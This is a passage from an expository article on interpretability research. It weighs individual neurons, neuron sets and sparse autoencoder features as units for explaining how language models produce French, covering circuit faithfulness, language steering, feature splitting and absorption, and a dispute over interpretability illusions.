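If the model scores 3.6 with only the kept units, 4.0 when intact and 0 with every unit replaced, faithfulness is 0.9. A good set of units has a faithfulness near 1. Replacing that set and keeping everything else should give a value near 0.

About 200 neurons came close to both ideals, and circuits made of SAE features were not clearly smaller. Earlier comparisons favoured SAE features partly because they used the MLP layer's output vector, which required circuits about 100 times as large as those made of individual neurons' activations. Estimating contributions more accurately removed the rest of the gap.

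This is good evidence that neurons can be a practical unit for tracing a behaviour. But the neurons in a small circuit can still do other things in other sentences, and their labels may not describe what they do in the sentence being traced. On addition problems, for example, one neuron in the chat version of the model contributed almost only when the answer ended in 7, but its automatic label describes years in texts about US presidents or historical timelines.

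The evidence on French comes from 54 prompts in which the same model had to give the opposites of six words in each of nine languages. Arora and colleagues found hundreds of neurons whose contribution strongly depended on the language. About ten met their threshold for French. One, whose label begins "French connectors or conjunctions", contributed more on every French prompt than on any prompt in another language. They suggest that such neurons may handle narrow parts of a language, such as producing one part of speech. They found no neuron that controlled the output language by itself.

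The method can find influential single neurons. For most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing one neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The method's failure to find such a neuron for language is therefore some evidence that there isn't one, although the result comes from one model and very short answers.

The claim that particular neurons are specific to French has weaker support. There were only six French prompts, each the same question about a different word, so a neuron that responds to one French word in the question could score perfectly. The nine languages compared also left out close relatives of some of them. Dutch was not included, for example, and one of the neurons selected for German has a label about Dutch articles and conjunctions.

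Even a single neuron can be too large a unit to label. In Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative, so Arora and colleagues label positive and negative activations separately. One neuron's label for positive activations is about chemical production processes, while its label for negative activations lists words such as the French verb forms "pourrait" and "pourra". If these labels are right, "French" could describe this neuron only when its activation is negative.

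### Steering with sets of neurons

If no single neuron controls the output language, a large set might. Gurgurov and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with six simple questions, such as "What is your name?", translated into 21 languages. They used LAPE to select a set of neurons for each language, then tried to make the model answer in a language other than that of the question:

1. Set the neurons for the question's language to zero or a small negative value.
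2. For each neuron in the target language's set, add its average activation on text in that language.
3. Let the model answer, and use a language classifier to check which language it wrote.

In one successful case, the model answered a French question about its name in Korean. The next table gives the success rates over all the languages for sets of different sizes. The researchers drew the sets from the neurons with the lowest LAPE scores, and the first column gives the percentage of neurons they drew from.

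| Selection | Neurons in the French set | Target neurons raised only | Source neurons also switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 269 | 30.5% | 42.3% |
| Top 2% | 615 | 36.6% | 48.0% |
| Top 3% | 988 | 40.7% | 52.3% |
| Top 4% | 1,376 | 42.7% | 54.7% |
| Top 5% | 1,786 | 43.3% | 55.4% |

Larger sets worked better, but with diminishing returns. Going from 1 to 2 per cent added nearly six points when the source neurons were also off, and going from 4 to 5 per cent added less than one. Adding the average to each activation also worked better than replacing the activation with the average, which reached at most 43.0 per cent. The researchers think addition helps more because it preserves more of what the neurons already represented.

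These results are evidence that the sets help to determine the output language. They don't show that every neuron in a set contributes, since a few influential ones could produce most of the effect. The smallest French set has 269 neurons, so the experiment can't show what one or ten would do. The comparison of success rates also doesn't include random neurons, which would show how often a disturbance of the same size changes the language.

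Steering worked better for languages that probably had more training text, such as Chinese and German, and less consistently for others. The classifier checked only which language the model wrote in, and Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that the quality and fluency of the answers need more rigorous evaluation.

Switching off a language's set of neurons did not always remove that language. In a test with 70 English questions, progressively switching off the neurons for several widely used languages often made the model answer in another language, but some answers in English, Spanish and French remained. A set can therefore be useful for steering the model towards French without containing everything the model needs to produce it.

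### Sparse autoencoder features as the unit

The main argument for SAE features is that they can separate meanings that share neurons. In the "social security" example, an autoencoder could learn the combination of A, B and C as one feature and "prime factors" as another. The researcher could then label the features instead of the neurons.

Deng and colleagues looked for such features in three models, using the same sentences in ten languages. They ranked the features by mean difference. For most languages the top feature scored far above the rest, although for some the second also scored high. This is closer to one unit per language than the hundreds of neurons found in Llama, but mean difference has the same weaknesses for features as for neurons.

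The features weren't always specific to one language either. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, and ablating it in those layers changed the loss on both languages. The extra damage from ablating several French features together suggests that no single feature accounted for all of the model's ability in French.

To ablate a feature, Deng and colleagues removed the token vector's entire component along the feature's direction. If d is that direction, scaled to length 1, the calculation is

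new vector = old vector − (old vector · d) × d

Removing one feature's direction can also change the signal from another feature. Suppose the French direction is (1, 0) and the Spanish direction is (0.6, 0.8). A Spanish feature with an activation of 5 produces the vector (3, 4), and removing the French component leaves (0, 4). This changes the Spanish signal even though the French feature was inactive. A rise in loss on Spanish text could therefore come from either overlapping directions or a feature shared by both languages.

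The same study also used the features for steering, but not in the way the Llama experiment used neurons. The researchers subtracted the model's average activations in one language from those in another to get a steering vector, and added it only on tokens where features for the original language were active. In Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate for French was 96.1 per cent with this method and 86.8 per cent with the vector alone. But the method with features changed three layers and the other only one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the features. For Thai, the method with features did worse, at 78.0 per cent against 88.4. Since the steering vector makes the change and the features only determine where it is applied, these results are better evidence that the features detect a language than that they control it.

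The first argument against SAE features is the reconstruction error, the part of the vector that the autoencoder leaves out. In the circuit comparison, Arora and colleagues counted this error as a unit when its estimated contribution was large enough, so a circuit of SAE features could include a part that nobody can label. Neurons leave no such remainder, because together they are exactly what the MLP layer computes.

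Two other problems, splitting and absorption, affect the labels directly. In splitting, an autoencoder represents one concept with several narrower features. A smaller autoencoder might have a single feature for French, while a larger one has separate features for French recipes, French law and French conversation. Whether there is "a French feature" then depends partly on the autoencoder size the researcher chose.

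In absorption, a general feature stays inactive where a more specific one is active. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature for French and another for the word "les", and the second already includes the French direction. The autoencoder can then use one fewer active feature by leaving the French one off whenever "les" occurs. If words with features like this make up 20 per cent of French tokens, the French feature's recall can't exceed 0.8, even if the model represents all of those words as French. The autoencoder would be causing the low recall, but someone who tested only the feature could attribute it to the model.

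Deng and colleagues note that the training text for their autoencoders was not a carefully chosen multilingual collection. If French was rare in that text, the autoencoders' features may describe it poorly.

### A dispute about directions

SAE features are directions in a model's activations, and researchers can also search for directions without an autoencoder. Makelov and colleagues showed how a swap along a direction can work through a route the model doesn't normally use. To test for this, they drop the part of the direction that later layers ignore and repeat the swap. If most of the effect disappears, they regard the original result as an illusion.

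Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects sound explanations. Their example is a small network that copies its input, x, by multiplying each unit's activation by its output weight and summing the results.

| Unit | Activation | Output weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | x | 1 |

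Only unit 3 carries the input to the output. If the input is 1 and we set unit 3 to the value it has for an input of 5, the output changes from 1 to 5, as it should. Unit 3 corresponds to the direction (0, 0, 1), which is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Swapping along the second part alone changes the output only to 1.8, so by this test the effect of unit 3 would be an illusion.

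The calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened direction, although the usual formula for a swap requires a length of 1. With rescaling, the output is 5 again and unit 3 passes the test. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the supposed illusion larger, which doesn't fit this arithmetic. But the direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally also passes after rescaling, and the test should reject that kind of direction. The example therefore exposes a weakness in the test, though not quite the one Wu and colleagues describe.

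The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. The model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and swaps along directions in its MLP layers changed its answer as predicted in at most 4.2 per cent of cases. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. The original study instead measured how far the swaps shifted the model's preference between the names, and that preference can shift a lot without reversing the answer.

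This reflects a disagreement about what an intervention should establish. Wu and colleagues would treat an unused route as an interesting fact about the network, not as an illusion. That seems reasonable if the goal is to learn which changes can make a model write French. But a route that only an intervention activates doesn't explain how the model processes French in ordinary use.

### The same tests for a set or a feature

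An SAE feature or a weighted sum of neurons still needs all the earlier tests. Either one produces a number for each token, so a researcher has to choose a threshold, measure precision on ordinary text and look for Catalan sentences that activate it. The supposed reasoning features that Ma and colleagues tested failed a search for counterexamples, and researchers needed separate tests of reading and writing to show what the French feature in Gemma 3 does.

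Some of the tests need stricter controls when the unit is larger than a single neuron. There are about 309 billion ways to choose three of Pythia-70M's 12,288 neurons, so a search over sets has many more chances to find a good score by luck than a search over single neurons. The researcher should fix which neurons are in the set, and their weights, before testing it on new text.

For a learned direction, the controls should include random directions, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top examples for random directions look meaningful about as often as those for neurons. For an SAE feature, it also helps to train a second autoencoder from a different random starting point. If the second one has no similar French feature, the label may depend on an accident of training.
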